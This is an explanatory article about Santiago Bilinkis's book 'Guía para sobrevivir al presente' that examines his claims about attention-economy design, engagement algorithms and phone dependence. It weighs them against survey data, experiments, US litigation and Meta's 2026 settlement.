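# Santiago Bilinkis's "Guía para sobrevivir al presente": algorithms, attention and the path to his writing on AI

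## How a technology enthusiast came to write about phone dependence (2013–2018)

*Guía para sobrevivir al presente* (Guide to Surviving the Present) is a 2019 book by Santiago Bilinkis, an Argentine entrepreneur who writes and broadcasts about science and technology. It is about the time people spend on phones, social media and streaming services. Bilinkis argues that companies design these products to keep people using them for as long as possible, and he advises readers on how to reclaim some of that time.

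Bilinkis came to the subject from the business side of technology. He studied economics at the Universidad de San Andrés and co-founded Officenet, an office-supplies company in Argentina and Brazil that the US chain Staples later bought. He then became a founding partner of Quasar Ventures, a firm that starts technology companies. On his website, he lists organising TEDxRíodelaPlata, a local offshoot of the TED talks, writing a column for the newspaper La Nación and giving about 60 corporate talks a year. He also had a regular slot on the radio programme *Basta de Todo*, co-presented for several seasons with Gerry Garbulsky, and the book grew out of that slot.

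### Attention, engagement and recommendation

The book belongs to a debate about the attention economy, the market in which companies compete for people's attention, usually to sell it to advertisers. Commercial television already worked this way. Phones extended the competition to the whole day and let companies measure the result for each person. The usual measure is engagement, which is how much and how often people use a service, counted in clicks, likes, watch time and return visits.

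Companies raise engagement partly through recommendation algorithms, software that predicts how a user will react to each item and uses the predictions to choose what to show. A video app, for example, records what each user has watched, skipped and liked. When someone opens the app, the software compares that person's record with those of other users and estimates how likely the person is to click on each of many candidate videos and how long they will watch. It puts the videos with the highest scores at the top of the screen, then adds the person's reaction to the record for use in later predictions. The company chooses what the software should predict and maximise, and the software selects videos for each viewer without an employee's involvement. If the company chooses watch time, the software will favour whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards.

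In a La Nación column of 8 April 2018, Bilinkis wrote that the platforms employ brilliant minds to increase users' "dependencia" (dependence), and put "engagement" in brackets as a synonym. This gives engagement a harsher meaning, because dependence implies that stopping would be hard. Someone who opens a map every morning to check the traffic counts as highly engaged, yet could stop tomorrow without distress. Figures on clicks and hours don't distinguish heavy use from lost control, so readers have to check in each case which one his evidence concerns.

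### The optimistic years

Little in his earlier work pointed towards this criticism. According to *Santiago Bilinkis*, a speaker profile from the Latin American steel association Alacero, he won a place in 2010 at Singularity University, which taught about emerging technologies on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. In El Cronista's *Si los bancos no entienden el dinero digital terminarán como Kodak* (If banks don't understand digital money they'll end up like Kodak), an interviewer later asked him which innovation dazzled him, and he chose digital money. He said that everything changes once an analogue good becomes digital, and pointed out that the world's largest photography company had gone bankrupt when people were taking more photographs than ever.

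The radio slot was similar in spirit. In *Se vienen los robots* (The robots are coming), Garbulsky and Bilinkis (2013) sorted robots by what they could do for people. Some went where people could not, such as Mars or the open ocean. Others helped at home, and the presenters linked to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a machine that folded laundry and a video of a blind man at the wheel of Google's self-driving car. A third group kept people company, including robots for bathing patients and living with the elderly. The presenters ended the list with sex robots, joking about how to phrase it.

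His first book, *Pasaje al futuro* (Passage to the Future, 2014), went further. According to the blurb, the first person able to live a thousand years had probably already been born, and artificial replacements for diseased organs were not far off. The blurb also included a question about whether readers would like to give their child Einstein's intelligence or Steve Jobs's creativity. Penguin Random House, which offered the book abroad as *Ticket to the Future*, claimed that science had evolved more in the previous ten years than in the five centuries before. Publishers write such copy to sell books, so it is a poor guide to how carefully Bilinkis argued. But he later described the book himself as an enthusiastic look at the "fantastic opportunities" that technology would bring.

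Bilinkis did see dangers in those years, mostly for people and companies that failed to keep up. In *La digitalización del mundo y la economía que se viene* (The digitalisation of the world and the coming economy), a talk at an economics panel, Bilinkis (2015) offered advice on how to "survive the future" and avoid the fate of firms that had gone under. He warned his listeners that they could not carry on as they were. Four years later he used nearly the same phrase in the title of a book, with "the present" in place of "the future", but the threat now came from products that people had already adopted.

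The December 2016 episode on deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks of simple computing units on examples, falls between the two positions. In *Aprendizaje profundo*, Bilinkis and Garbulsky (2016) presented computers that can learn as an enormous change. They linked to material on a program that taught itself Atari games, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users, an IBM system that invents recipes and a pop song composed by AI. They also linked to a talk by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about machines more intelligent than humans, so the audience could hear about risk too, though of a distant and dramatic kind. None of the links dealt with the learning software that was already choosing videos and posts for the programme's listeners.

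### The change of mind in 2018

In a December 2019 article in the magazine *Revista BCR*, also titled *Guía para sobrevivir al presente*, Bilinkis (2019) dated his change of mind to March 2018, when he devoted a radio episode to the addictive relationship people were developing with their devices. He wrote that the subject captivated him, then worried him deeply, until he felt that a book about it was necessary and urgent. He gave this account while presenting the book, and authors tend to tidy such stories, but the dated record fits it well.

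The April column followed within weeks. In it Bilinkis referred readers to the radio episode, "Celuadictos" (roughly, "phone addicts"), and gave some results from a survey he had run while preparing the episode. He began with the familiar worry about teenagers, then wrote that adults were just as addicted. He added, attributing the figure to Nokia, that people switch on their devices 150 times in 16 waking hours, or about once every six minutes. He then introduced the argument that users' attention is the product that free services sell, and ended with ideas for redesigned apps. Several passages from the column reappear almost word for word in the 2019 article.

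In August he moved from the individual to relationships. In *(Des)conectados* ((Dis)connected), Bilinkis (2018) asked whether constant connection had left people closer or further apart. He pointed listeners to "Connected, but alone?", a talk by Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology, and to another in which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar asks whether the internet can give people more friends. Bilinkis returned to personal ties in the 2019 article, whose first scene is a dinner where many of the guests are more connected to their screens than to each other.

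### What the survey of 1,500 people can show

The survey is the only evidence in these pieces that Bilinkis gathered himself. He questioned 1,500 people of all ages and reported the results twice, selecting somewhat different answers each time.

| Answer | Column, April 2018 | Article, December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| My own relationship with my devices is addictive | 78% of under-21s, 75% of those older | three in four |
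| Other people are addicted to their phones | – | 97% |
| I would like more control over my impulses | 70% | seven in ten |
| I would like others to use devices less in company | 85% | "almost all" |
| I would rather go a month without sex than without my phone | – | almost 40% of under-25s |

On the last question, he added, 20% would hold out for as long as a year.

Bilinkis did not explain in either piece how he found his respondents, which matters more than how many there were. If he had drawn 1,500 people at random from the population, chance alone would rarely move a result of 75% by more than about two percentage points. But a large sample does not correct the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. If exactly half of all Argentines considered their phone use addictive, and they were three times as likely as the other half to answer a poll on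 the subject, the poll would report 75%. A radio columnist who asks the public about phone addiction will tend to hear from people who are bothered by the subject and from people who are on their phones at the time. The figures therefore describe only those who answered and cannot be used to estimate what share of Argentines, or of people in general, feel the same.

The comparison between age groups is a little more reliable, because any slant in the sample that affected both groups equally would largely cancel out. The three-point gap is also small, since chance could easily produce a gap of four points even between two random groups of 750. So the survey gives no sign that the young respondents were much worse off than the older ones, which was the column's main point. Whether this holds outside the sample is less clear. Adults who notice and answer such a poll may use their phones more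 than most adults, and that alone would bring the two figures closer.

The gap between 97% and 75% means that about a fifth of respondents saw addiction in others but not in themselves. They may be right rather than in denial. If three quarters of people really were addicted, nearly everyone, including people who use their phones moderately, could truthfully say that others are addicted.

The word "addictive" is also difficult to interpret, because people use it even about snacks and television series. A respondent who ticks it may mean only "I use this thing too much". To make a diagnosis, a clinician checks a person's symptoms against agreed criteria and asks how much harm they do. *Los niños y las nuevas tecnologías* (Children and new technologies), in the Cuban newspaper Guerrillero, noted that medicine did not yet recognise phone addiction as a diagnosis, but added that specialists see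 a likeness to the loss of control in gambling or drug addiction. A writer for Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, thought health professionals were unlikely to equate it with addiction to cocaine or tobacco. Neither outlet is a medical authority, and they lean in different directions on how serious the problem is, but both treat the everyday word more cautiously than Bilinkis did.

Researchers who want more than a self-description ask about individual symptoms. Interviewers for the survey *Uso de dispositivos celulares en adultos de CABA* (Mobile phone use among adults in the city of Buenos Aires) used the EDAS-18, a smartphone dependence scale from 2020. Its questions cover anxiety, craving or withdrawal, interference with daily life, and time of use, and the answers place each person at no, moderate or high risk. Someone who feels "addicted" because of a few glances at the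 phone over dinner could be rated at no risk, while someone who would never use the word could be rated at high risk. A high score is a warning sign that a clinician would still have to look into.

Bilinkis's question about control comes closest to measuring a symptom of dependence. Seven in ten respondents wanted more control over their impulses, which suggests a conflict between what they did and what they wished to do. People feel the same conflict about food, money and exercise, usually without having a disorder. The survey supports the modest claim that many people in his audience were unhappy with their own habits, which was reason enough to write a book of advice for them. The survey does not show how common phone dependence is, or that the companies caused it.

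### The book and its aim

The book came out in 2019 with the subtitle *Atrapados en la era digital* (Trapped in the digital age). Bilinkis had just launched it when he spoke at an awards event for technology managers, which the business newspaper El Cronista covered in *Entendieron cómo funciona nuestra mente para que hagamos lo que les conviene* (They understood how our mind works so that we do what suits them). He told the audience that users are naive and that companies are selling them "buzones" (mailboxes), Argentine slang for a con. He mostly blamed a lack of information. As an example, he described a talk to sixth-grade pupils about the sleep they were losing to Instagram, YouTube, Netflix and Fortnite. He said the children were astonished and "understood everything" after a class assignment, but he did not say whether any of them went to bed earlier.

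At the same event, Bilinkis described a second purpose for the book. He compared it to Eudeba's student guide, which sets out the degree courses available in Argentina, and said his version was for adults and should help them work out which skills the coming job market would demand. This purpose is much closer to his concerns in 2015. On his website, he describes the 2019 book as a practical guide to decision-making, cognitive biases and critical thinking, and the short description does not mention phones. Both this book and *Pasaje al futuro* are now free to download there.

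In the December 2019 article, Bilinkis stated his aim most fully. He wanted readers to lose their naivety about what devices were doing to their lives, to see the potential along with the risks, and to prepare themselves, their children and their organisations. He was not trying to turn them against technology or asking them to renounce YouTube, Netflix, WhatsApp or social networks, and he called the idea of giving up mobile phones crazy. His plan relies heavily on awareness, though in the April 2018 column he had been more doubtful, calling awareness the first step in facing an addiction but probably not enough.

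## The 2019 argument: free services sell their users' attention

In the December 2019 article, Bilinkis said he would argue throughout the book that people depend on their devices because of how internet companies earn their money. He asked who is the buyer, who is the seller and what is the product when someone uses Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or Gmail without paying. He reasoned that the advertiser is the buyer, because it pays, and that the company collecting the money, such as Facebook or Google, is the seller. That leaves the user, so he concluded, "¡el producto sos vos!" (the product is you!), or more precisely, your time and attention.

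Saying that free services sell their users' attention is more accurate than saying they sell the users. An advertiser buys only the chance to show a message to someone who may respond to it. A platform has more of these chances to sell when people stay longer, and can charge more for each when it knows more about them.

Bilinkis argued that because these companies sell attention, they need to keep people using their services, so they hire leading experts in neuroscience, psychology and behavioural economics. These experts work on persuasive design, the use of psychology in a product's features to change what its users do. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the last one. Both remove a natural stopping point. Algorithms then pick the content most likely to keep the user there, and notifications use sounds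 and badges to bring back people who have put the phone down.

He gave more examples in a talk at TEDxRíodelaPlata. According to Video Highlight's *Cómo nos manipulan en las redes sociales* (How they manipulate us on social networks), an automatic summary of the talk, he described Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab and cited former Facebook executives who admitted to knowingly exploiting mental weaknesses.

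Few people dispute that free services make money by selling their users' attention. The Center for Digital Democracy, a Washington advocacy group, made the same argument about Facebook's parent company in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), calling young people's attention "the inventory it sells". But a company can hold attention in good ways as well as bad ones. Newspapers have long sold their readers' attention to advertisers, and an editor can keep readers by printing better articles. The argument explains why platforms try to keep people, but we need other evidence to show how well they succeed and whether the people they keep are worse off.

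### Competition with sleep, and the case of Netflix

Bilinkis argued that everyone in the attention economy competes with everyone else, because a day has only so many hours. While a deodorant competes with other deodorants, he saw Facebook as competing with Twitter and also with Netflix, Spotify, Gmail, Fortnite and the PlayStation. By the same reasoning, these services also compete with conversation and sleep.

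Bilinkis relied mainly on remarks by Reed Hastings, then the chief executive of Netflix. He quoted Hastings as saying in April 2017 that people who become addicted to a show stay up very late, that Netflix ultimately competes with sleep, and that sleep represents a very large amount of available time. In his 2018 column, Bilinkis had used a shorter version, also in quotation marks, which named the pillow as Netflix's main competitor. That version looks like a paraphrase, because the longer quotation doesn't mention a pillow. He also cited a tweet from Netflix's account calling sleep its greatest enemy. He concluded that Hastings was openly willing to make people act against their own health for profit, whereas tobacco executives had at least been on the defensive.

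This reading is harsh, since Hastings may have been boasting about how much room the company had to grow. His remark still shows that he thought of late-night viewing as an opportunity, but not how much sleep people lose because of Netflix.

Netflix is also an awkward example for an argument about advertising. Bilinkis wrote that every minute spent on something else is a minute "these companies" cannot sell to advertisers, but in 2019 Netflix had no ad-supported plan and relied on subscription revenue. If a free video site earns one cent in advertising for every minute watched, an extra hour of viewing earns it 60 cents. A service that charges a flat ten dollars a month earns nothing more from that hour and pays slightly more to deliver the video. It benefits only if the extra viewing makes the subscriber less likely to cancel.

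Netflix had a weaker reason to keep people watching, because it gains little from further hours once subscribers feel sure that the service is worth the fee. Sony and the makers of Fortnite wanted people's time because they sold games, consoles and items inside games. All these companies compete for time, as Bilinkis claims, since each gains something when people use its product more, but they did not all sell that time to advertisers. Netflix moved closer to his description in 2022, when it introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements.

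### The figure of 150 checks a day

To show that users were losing the battle for their attention, Bilinkis relied on an already old Nokia figure of 150 phone checks a day, or one every 6.4 waking minutes.

Nokia arrived at the figure of 150 looks a day in 2010, counting basic phones along with smartphones, according to PhoneArena's *Average user looks at phone 150 times a day*. Earlier studies had found fewer than 100. Tomi Ahonen, a consultant and former Nokia executive, then helped spread the number. Belic (2012), in *Tomi Ahonen*, reported a conference speech in which Ahonen credited it to Nokia and gave a figure of 82 for Africa. In 2013 the investment analyst Mary Meeker put the number on a slide, citing Ahonen. People opened the slides more than 1.3 million times in a week, according to *150 times a day*, a column in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

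What people used their phones for matters even more than the figure's date. According to NDTV, an Indian news outlet, Ahonen's breakdown of the 150 checks included 22 calls made, received or avoided and 23 text messages sent or received. Those 45 checks, 30% of the total, have nothing to do with feeds or recommendation algorithms. The figure is from 2010 and includes basic phones, so it can show that people looked at their phones often, but not how Instagram or YouTube had affected them by 2018.

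Later figures are lower. *How we use our smartphones twice as much as we think* (2015) described a PLOS ONE study that compared people's estimates of their phone use with their actual use. The participants checked their phones about 85 times a day, or once every 11 minutes, twice as often as they thought. In 2017 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 2,000 American consumers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the results implied more than 12 billion looks a day among an estimated 264 million smartphone owners, or about 45 each. If those people also underestimated by half, the true number would be around 90, close to the 85 in the earlier study. Deloitte's figure had held steady for three years but rose to 52 in the 2018 survey.

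Even the lower figures are high enough to support Bilinkis's point. Participants in the PLOS ONE study spent five hours a day on their phones, about a third of their waking time. He exaggerated again at the 2019 awards event for technology managers, where, according to El Cronista, he said that people consume at least 12 hours of digital content a day, including email and WhatsApp.

### Edited photographs and public like counts

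Bilinkis's second mechanism concerns how people see themselves. He began with the Spanish saying "pueblo chico, infierno grande" (small town, big hell). In a small town everyone knew everyone, so gossip was hard to escape. Moving to a city gave people some anonymity. Bilinkis argued that social networks have brought the small town back for all of society, because everyone people know can again watch what they do.

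In his account, two features make this worse. First, people share the best moments of their day, often after editing the photograph, so others get the impression that everyone else is having a wonderful time. Even if nobody lies, someone with 200 contacts who each post about one splendid day a month will see six or seven such posts a day and compare them with their own ordinary day. Second, people once had to guess from hints how much others approved of them, but now each post has a public count of likes.

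He added that knowing the images are unreal isn't enough, since their effect on people's satisfaction with their own lives is "inevitable". He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his stated aim of curing readers of their naivety. If knowledge can't weaken the effect, a book that informs readers won't help much with this part of the problem.

The mechanism also depends less on advertising than the first one. People chose flattering photographs for their albums long before anyone sold ads next to them, and a social network funded by donations would still fill up with pictures of holidays and weddings. But a company decides whether to display like counts and offer filters, and it may intensify the comparison most through those decisions.

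In the TEDx talk, Bilinkis gave small children and people looking for love as further examples of people whose weaknesses are exploited. Video Highlight lists videos designed to hold babies' attention and a lawsuit over a dating company's use of false profiles to get people to pay. The dating case is closer to ordinary fraud than to the sale of attention. Bilinkis also raised the objection that people had worried in the same way about radio, television and video games, and that Socrates had distrusted writing. He answered that phones reach further into life than those technologies did because they combine so many functions. This is a fair reason to consider phones separately, but it doesn't settle whether the worry is justified.

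### What engagement ranking selects

The claim that algorithms work against users' wishes is easier to test, because researchers can ask people what they want to see. In an invented example, Lucía opens an app with four new posts. The software has predicted how long she will look at each one, but if asked, she could say how much she wants to see it.

| Post | Predicted viewing time | How much she wants to see it (0–10) |
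|---|---|---|
| An insulting message about the party she supports | 50 seconds | 2 |
| A stranger's kitchen disaster | 40 seconds | 4 |
| A friend's news about a new job | 15 seconds | 9 |
| A notice that her street will have no water tomorrow | 5 seconds | 8 |

If the screen has room for two posts and the company ranks posts by viewing time, Lucía sees the insult and the kitchen, whereas ranking by her own ratings would show her the friend and the water notice. The software has learned to favour insults, without anyone programming it to, because she spends longer on them, perhaps reading the replies and getting angry.

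Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them.

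This is good evidence for one part of Bilinkis's argument, that a company that maximises engagement can end up showing people things they would not choose. It is narrower than his claim, because the result about preferences concerns political tweets on one platform, and Milli and colleagues did not measure dependence. They also examined ranking posts by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but it might also reinforce content that matched users' existing beliefs.

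### The dispute over addiction and harm

Bilinkis equated engagement with dependence, but many people who study or sell technology would disagree. One objection is that people use phones heavily because phones are useful. Craig Wigginton, a vice chairman at Deloitte, told the Journal of Accountancy, evidently as praise, that "we all are addicted" because of the value smartphones provide. Yet 47% of respondents to Deloitte's survey thought they used their phones too much, so usefulness cannot be the whole explanation.

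Another objection is that notifications may not cause most interruptions. Maxi Heitmayer, a researcher at the London School of Economics, wanted to learn how technology companies could make phones less disruptive, so he recorded people using their phones and watched the videos with them afterwards. He concluded that users mostly distract themselves, even when the phone is silent. This weakens the part of Bilinkis's argument that relies on notifications. But the participants were often surprised at how frequently they reached for the phone. Doing something repeatedly without noticing is at least a habit, and Bilinkis could reply that years of well-designed rewards had built it. Heitmayer's videos cannot show whether he would be right, because they don't record how the habit began.

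The dispute about harm is partly about how much social media affects people on average. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The best way to test this is to choose people at random to leave a platform and compare them with people who stay. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published two such experiments in 2025, with more than 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. One group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the other for only the first of those weeks. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one improved users' scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would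 move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 52% of it.

The effect is real but too small to fit easily with the idea that these two platforms make the typical user miserable. Critics of the platforms can reply that a small average may conceal large harm to a few people, and exploratory results suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. Participants could also spend the free time on other apps, and their friends stayed on the platforms, so the experiments cannot show what life would be like if everybody left. These are good reasons not to assume that 0.04 is the effect on a vulnerable teenager, but they don't show that the platforms make users in general miserable.

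### What the US trials established

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments in the United States have sued social media companies over addictive design. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) described two teenagers who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began in childhood. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

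The first of these cases to reach trial ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jury found that Meta's and Google's negligence had each been a "substantial factor" in harming her and that both companies had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). It also found that they had failed to warn users of the risks. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta had to pay 70%. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta appealed.

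A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and a substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. The verdict therefore supports Bilinkis's view that design can seriously harm a particular person and that the companies bear some of the blame, but it does not show how many people they have harmed. Other juries did not get the chance to confirm it. The next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two more plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, and on 2 November, Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap, the last remaining defendant, had also settled. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so a settlement is weak evidence about who was right.

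New Mexico courts have ordered Meta to pay two larger sums over issues other than addiction. In March a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled users about privacy and its handling of hate speech.

Meta's August settlement with nearly every US state is more relevant to Bilinkis's argument. It was worth up to $18 billion and included changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. Several of the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) correspond to complaints Bilinkis made in 2018 and 2019.

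| Bilinkis's complaint | Meta's commitment for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Services compete with sleep | A block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift |
| Companies want as much of people's time as possible | A two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift |
| Notifications pull people back | No notifications at night or in school hours, by default |
| Likes turn approval into a public number | No display of like counts |
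| Filters idealise photographs | No filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |
| Algorithms choose whatever keeps people there | A feed without personalised selection, for those who ask for it |

The last row contains the weakest commitment, and it concerns the part of the system Bilinkis considered central. Teenagers will still get the recommendation algorithm and autoplay unless they switch them off. In ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar compared the time limit to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The Center for Digital Democracy welcomed the changes but objected that Meta would keep selling young people's attention, and calculated that the payments came to roughly ten days of Meta's profit each year.

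Meta (2026) gave some support to the idea that everyone competes with everyone when it said that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit on Meta's apps will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Adults, whom Bilinkis considered just as addicted as teenagers, do not get these protections automatically. According to ABC News, they can turn on some of the controls individually, such as reminders about daily limits, but they cannot turn on the full set of teenage settings at once.

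## The book's advice on digital habits, and whether such advice works

Adults who want to use their phones less must therefore rely mainly on themselves, and Bilinkis meant his book to help them. According to El Cronista, he urges readers to notice how they use technology and learn how the apps and sites they use most work, so they can make informed decisions. He said at the awards event that the key to not ending up enslaved was to "empower users".

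### What Bilinkis tells readers to do

The first step is to find out how each app earns money. *Unveiling the Manipulation Tactics of Social Media Platforms*, ChatTube's automatic summary of Bilinkis's TEDx talk, includes his argument that people who know how a company makes money can recognise the behaviour it wants from them. For example, someone who opens a free video app to learn how to fix a tap, and knows that advertising funds the app, can expect more videos to follow. They can then switch off autoplay, watch the video about the tap and close the app.

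In the December 2019 article, Bilinkis extended the advice to children and organisations, and ended with a proposal to "turn the problem around completely". He wanted people to use their phones for shared experiences instead of each retreating into a separate screen. He objected mostly to solitary, passive use. A family that spends an evening filming a comic sketch is using its phones much as he hoped. But if the family posts the sketch, it gives the platform free content and has a reason to keep checking for likes. Shared use may therefore improve the evening but leave people just as dependent on their phones.

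The advice about work is more general. Bilinkis expected digitalisation to change people's tasks without eliminating jobs, and said that many of the new tasks would need skills people did not yet have. He recommended online courses and told people to take charge of their own training. He told companies that success breeds complacency, and that they now desperately needed the creative employees they used to push aside as a threat to order. In his remarks at the event, he did not list the skills people should learn, whereas Eudeba's guide lists degree courses.

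### Asking companies for better design

Bilinkis had made a different kind of proposal in the April 2018 column. After writing that awareness was probably not enough, he argued that "we need to rethink the design" of devices and platforms, using everything companies know about their users. He gave three examples:

- Netflix should send viewers to bed after three episodes in a row at night.
- When someone needs to concentrate and nothing is urgent, the phone should suggest focusing before it unlocks.
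- If Facebook detects that a user is at a social gathering, it should help the person connect with the people present instead of encouraging likes on photographs of people who are absent.

Bilinkis wanted technology to serve the life people want to live, not the life that others need them to live. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had made a similar appeal a year earlier in his TED talk *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (Harris, 2017). He asked for a "design renaissance" in which technology would encourage people to live the timeline they want.

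The three proposals would cost companies very different amounts. Netflix would lose little if a subscriber paying a flat fee went to bed. It already pauses after several episodes, but only to check whether anyone is still watching, and viewers can dismiss the prompt with one press of a button. Facebook would lose advertising time whenever it sent someone back to the party. It would also need to know where its users were and who was with them, so Bilinkis was asking for a kinder use of the same data collection that he warned about elsewhere.

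The phone proposal has come closest to reality. Google and Apple both announced tools for limiting screen time within a few months of the column, and independent developers went further. An app called one sec makes people pause for a breath when they try to open an app they have chosen to use less, then offers to close it. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 of its users over six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). The users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open the chosen apps, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. These people had installed one sec because they wanted to change, and the study had no comparison group, so the figures probably overstate its effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that the delay and the option to close the app helped, while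 a message prompting people to reflect did not. Friction therefore seems to matter more than the kind of suggestion Bilinkis had imagined.

### Knowing about manipulation and resisting it

The organisers of the TEDx talk promised a "creative counterattack" in which people would use technology without letting it control them, "or at least knowing it", according to the description reproduced by Video Highlight. The joke points to a weakness in the advice, because a person can understand why the next episode has started and watch it anyway.

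In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. They gave some participants an app that let them set daily time limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. In some groups, people who reached a limit had to wait up to 20 minutes for more time, or could get none until the next day.

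Nobody paid these participants to set limits, yet over 12 weeks they used the listed apps 22 minutes (16%) a day less than the control group. At that rate, the difference would be about 134 hours a year. People who were using their phones as they wished would have had no reason to restrict themselves, so the result is evidence of a problem with self-control. It is consistent with Bilinkis's survey, in which seven in ten respondents wanted more control over their impulses, and it measures behaviour, which is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

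The researchers also offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three after that. This suggests that using the apps makes people want to use them more later, and that cutting back reduces that desire. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though the exact share depends on the model's assumptions. If the estimate is roughly right, Bilinkis was correct that much of people's use goes against their own wishes, but wrong to equate engagement with dependence, because more than two thirds of use would remain without self-control problems.

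Information alone can sometimes change behaviour, especially if it makes people angry. In *A values-alignment intervention protects adolescents from the effects of food marketing* (2019), Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa had some American eighth-graders read an exposé of how food companies manipulate young people into eating junk food, while others had an ordinary lesson on healthy eating. Over the following three months or so, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the school cafeteria than boys in the ordinary lesson. The researchers found no such difference among girls. Bilinkis's talk to sixth-graders about Netflix and their sleep used the same approach, so it may have changed their behaviour as well as astonishing them. But a pupil in bed with a phone has to make the decision again every few minutes, rather than once at a cafeteria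 counter.

In a June 2025 episode about recovering digital freedom, Bilinkis offered a "not to do" list. In 2019 he had mostly wanted people to understand their apps and then choose well. With the list, people decide once, in advance, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's participants did when they set the next day's limit. But those participants also had software to enforce it.

### Blocking the internet, cutting back and quitting

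Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues tested a much stronger measure in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada and asked them to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still make calls, send text messages and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned some to start at once and others to wait two weeks as a comparison group.

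In the group that started first, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Mental health and well-being improved by roughly half a standard deviation, enough to put an average person ahead of about 69% of the population. Performance on a computer test of sustained attention improved by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which the researchers compared to reversing ten years of age-related decline. Participants also spent more time meeting people in person, exercising and being outdoors, which explained part of the benefit.

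These effects are many times larger than those in the experiments where people left Facebook or Instagram (0.06 and 0.04 standard deviations). One likely reason is that a phone without internet leaves no other feed to switch to. Another is that participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own mood, so hoping for a benefit may have raised their mood scores, though it is less likely to have improved their results on the attention test. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. They had volunteered, so most other people would probably find this even harder.

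Bilinkis never recommended disconnecting completely, and some evidence supports him. Penman (2026), in *¿Hacés scroll infinito para relajarte?*, reported on a study suggesting that more time online can make people more irritable and stressed, but described ways to cut down. La Nación's *Qué dice la ciencia sobre la utilidad de desconectarse de las redes* (2026) compared the benefits of reducing heavy use with those of disconnecting completely, which can leave people afraid of missing out. Julia Brailovskaia and colleagues tested both approaches in *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2022). They assigned 619 people in Germany to give up their smartphones for a week, to use them for an hour less each day, or to carry on as usual. Four months later, those who had quit were using their phones 38 minutes a day less than before the experiment, and those who had only cut back were using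 them 45 minutes less. The difference is small, but it suggests that people lose nothing in the long run by cutting back, which is easier than quitting.

### Personal habits or rules for platforms

Even advice that works does not change the companies' business model. A reader who turns off notifications does not help the neighbour who leaves them on, and the company still profits from finding new ways to bring both back. In 2018 Bilinkis partly accepted this point by asking for new designs, but he did not say who would make companies adopt designs that cost them money. In 2019 he said the key was to empower users, but that works only if enough users leave or change their settings for companies to notice.

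*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that such advice works. The researchers asked American university students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But students were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave together. Many of them were using the apps mainly because others did. Someone in that position can follow all of Bilinkis's advice, understand the business model perfectly and still sensibly decide to stay. A book of advice cannot solve this problem the way a rule that applies to everyone can.

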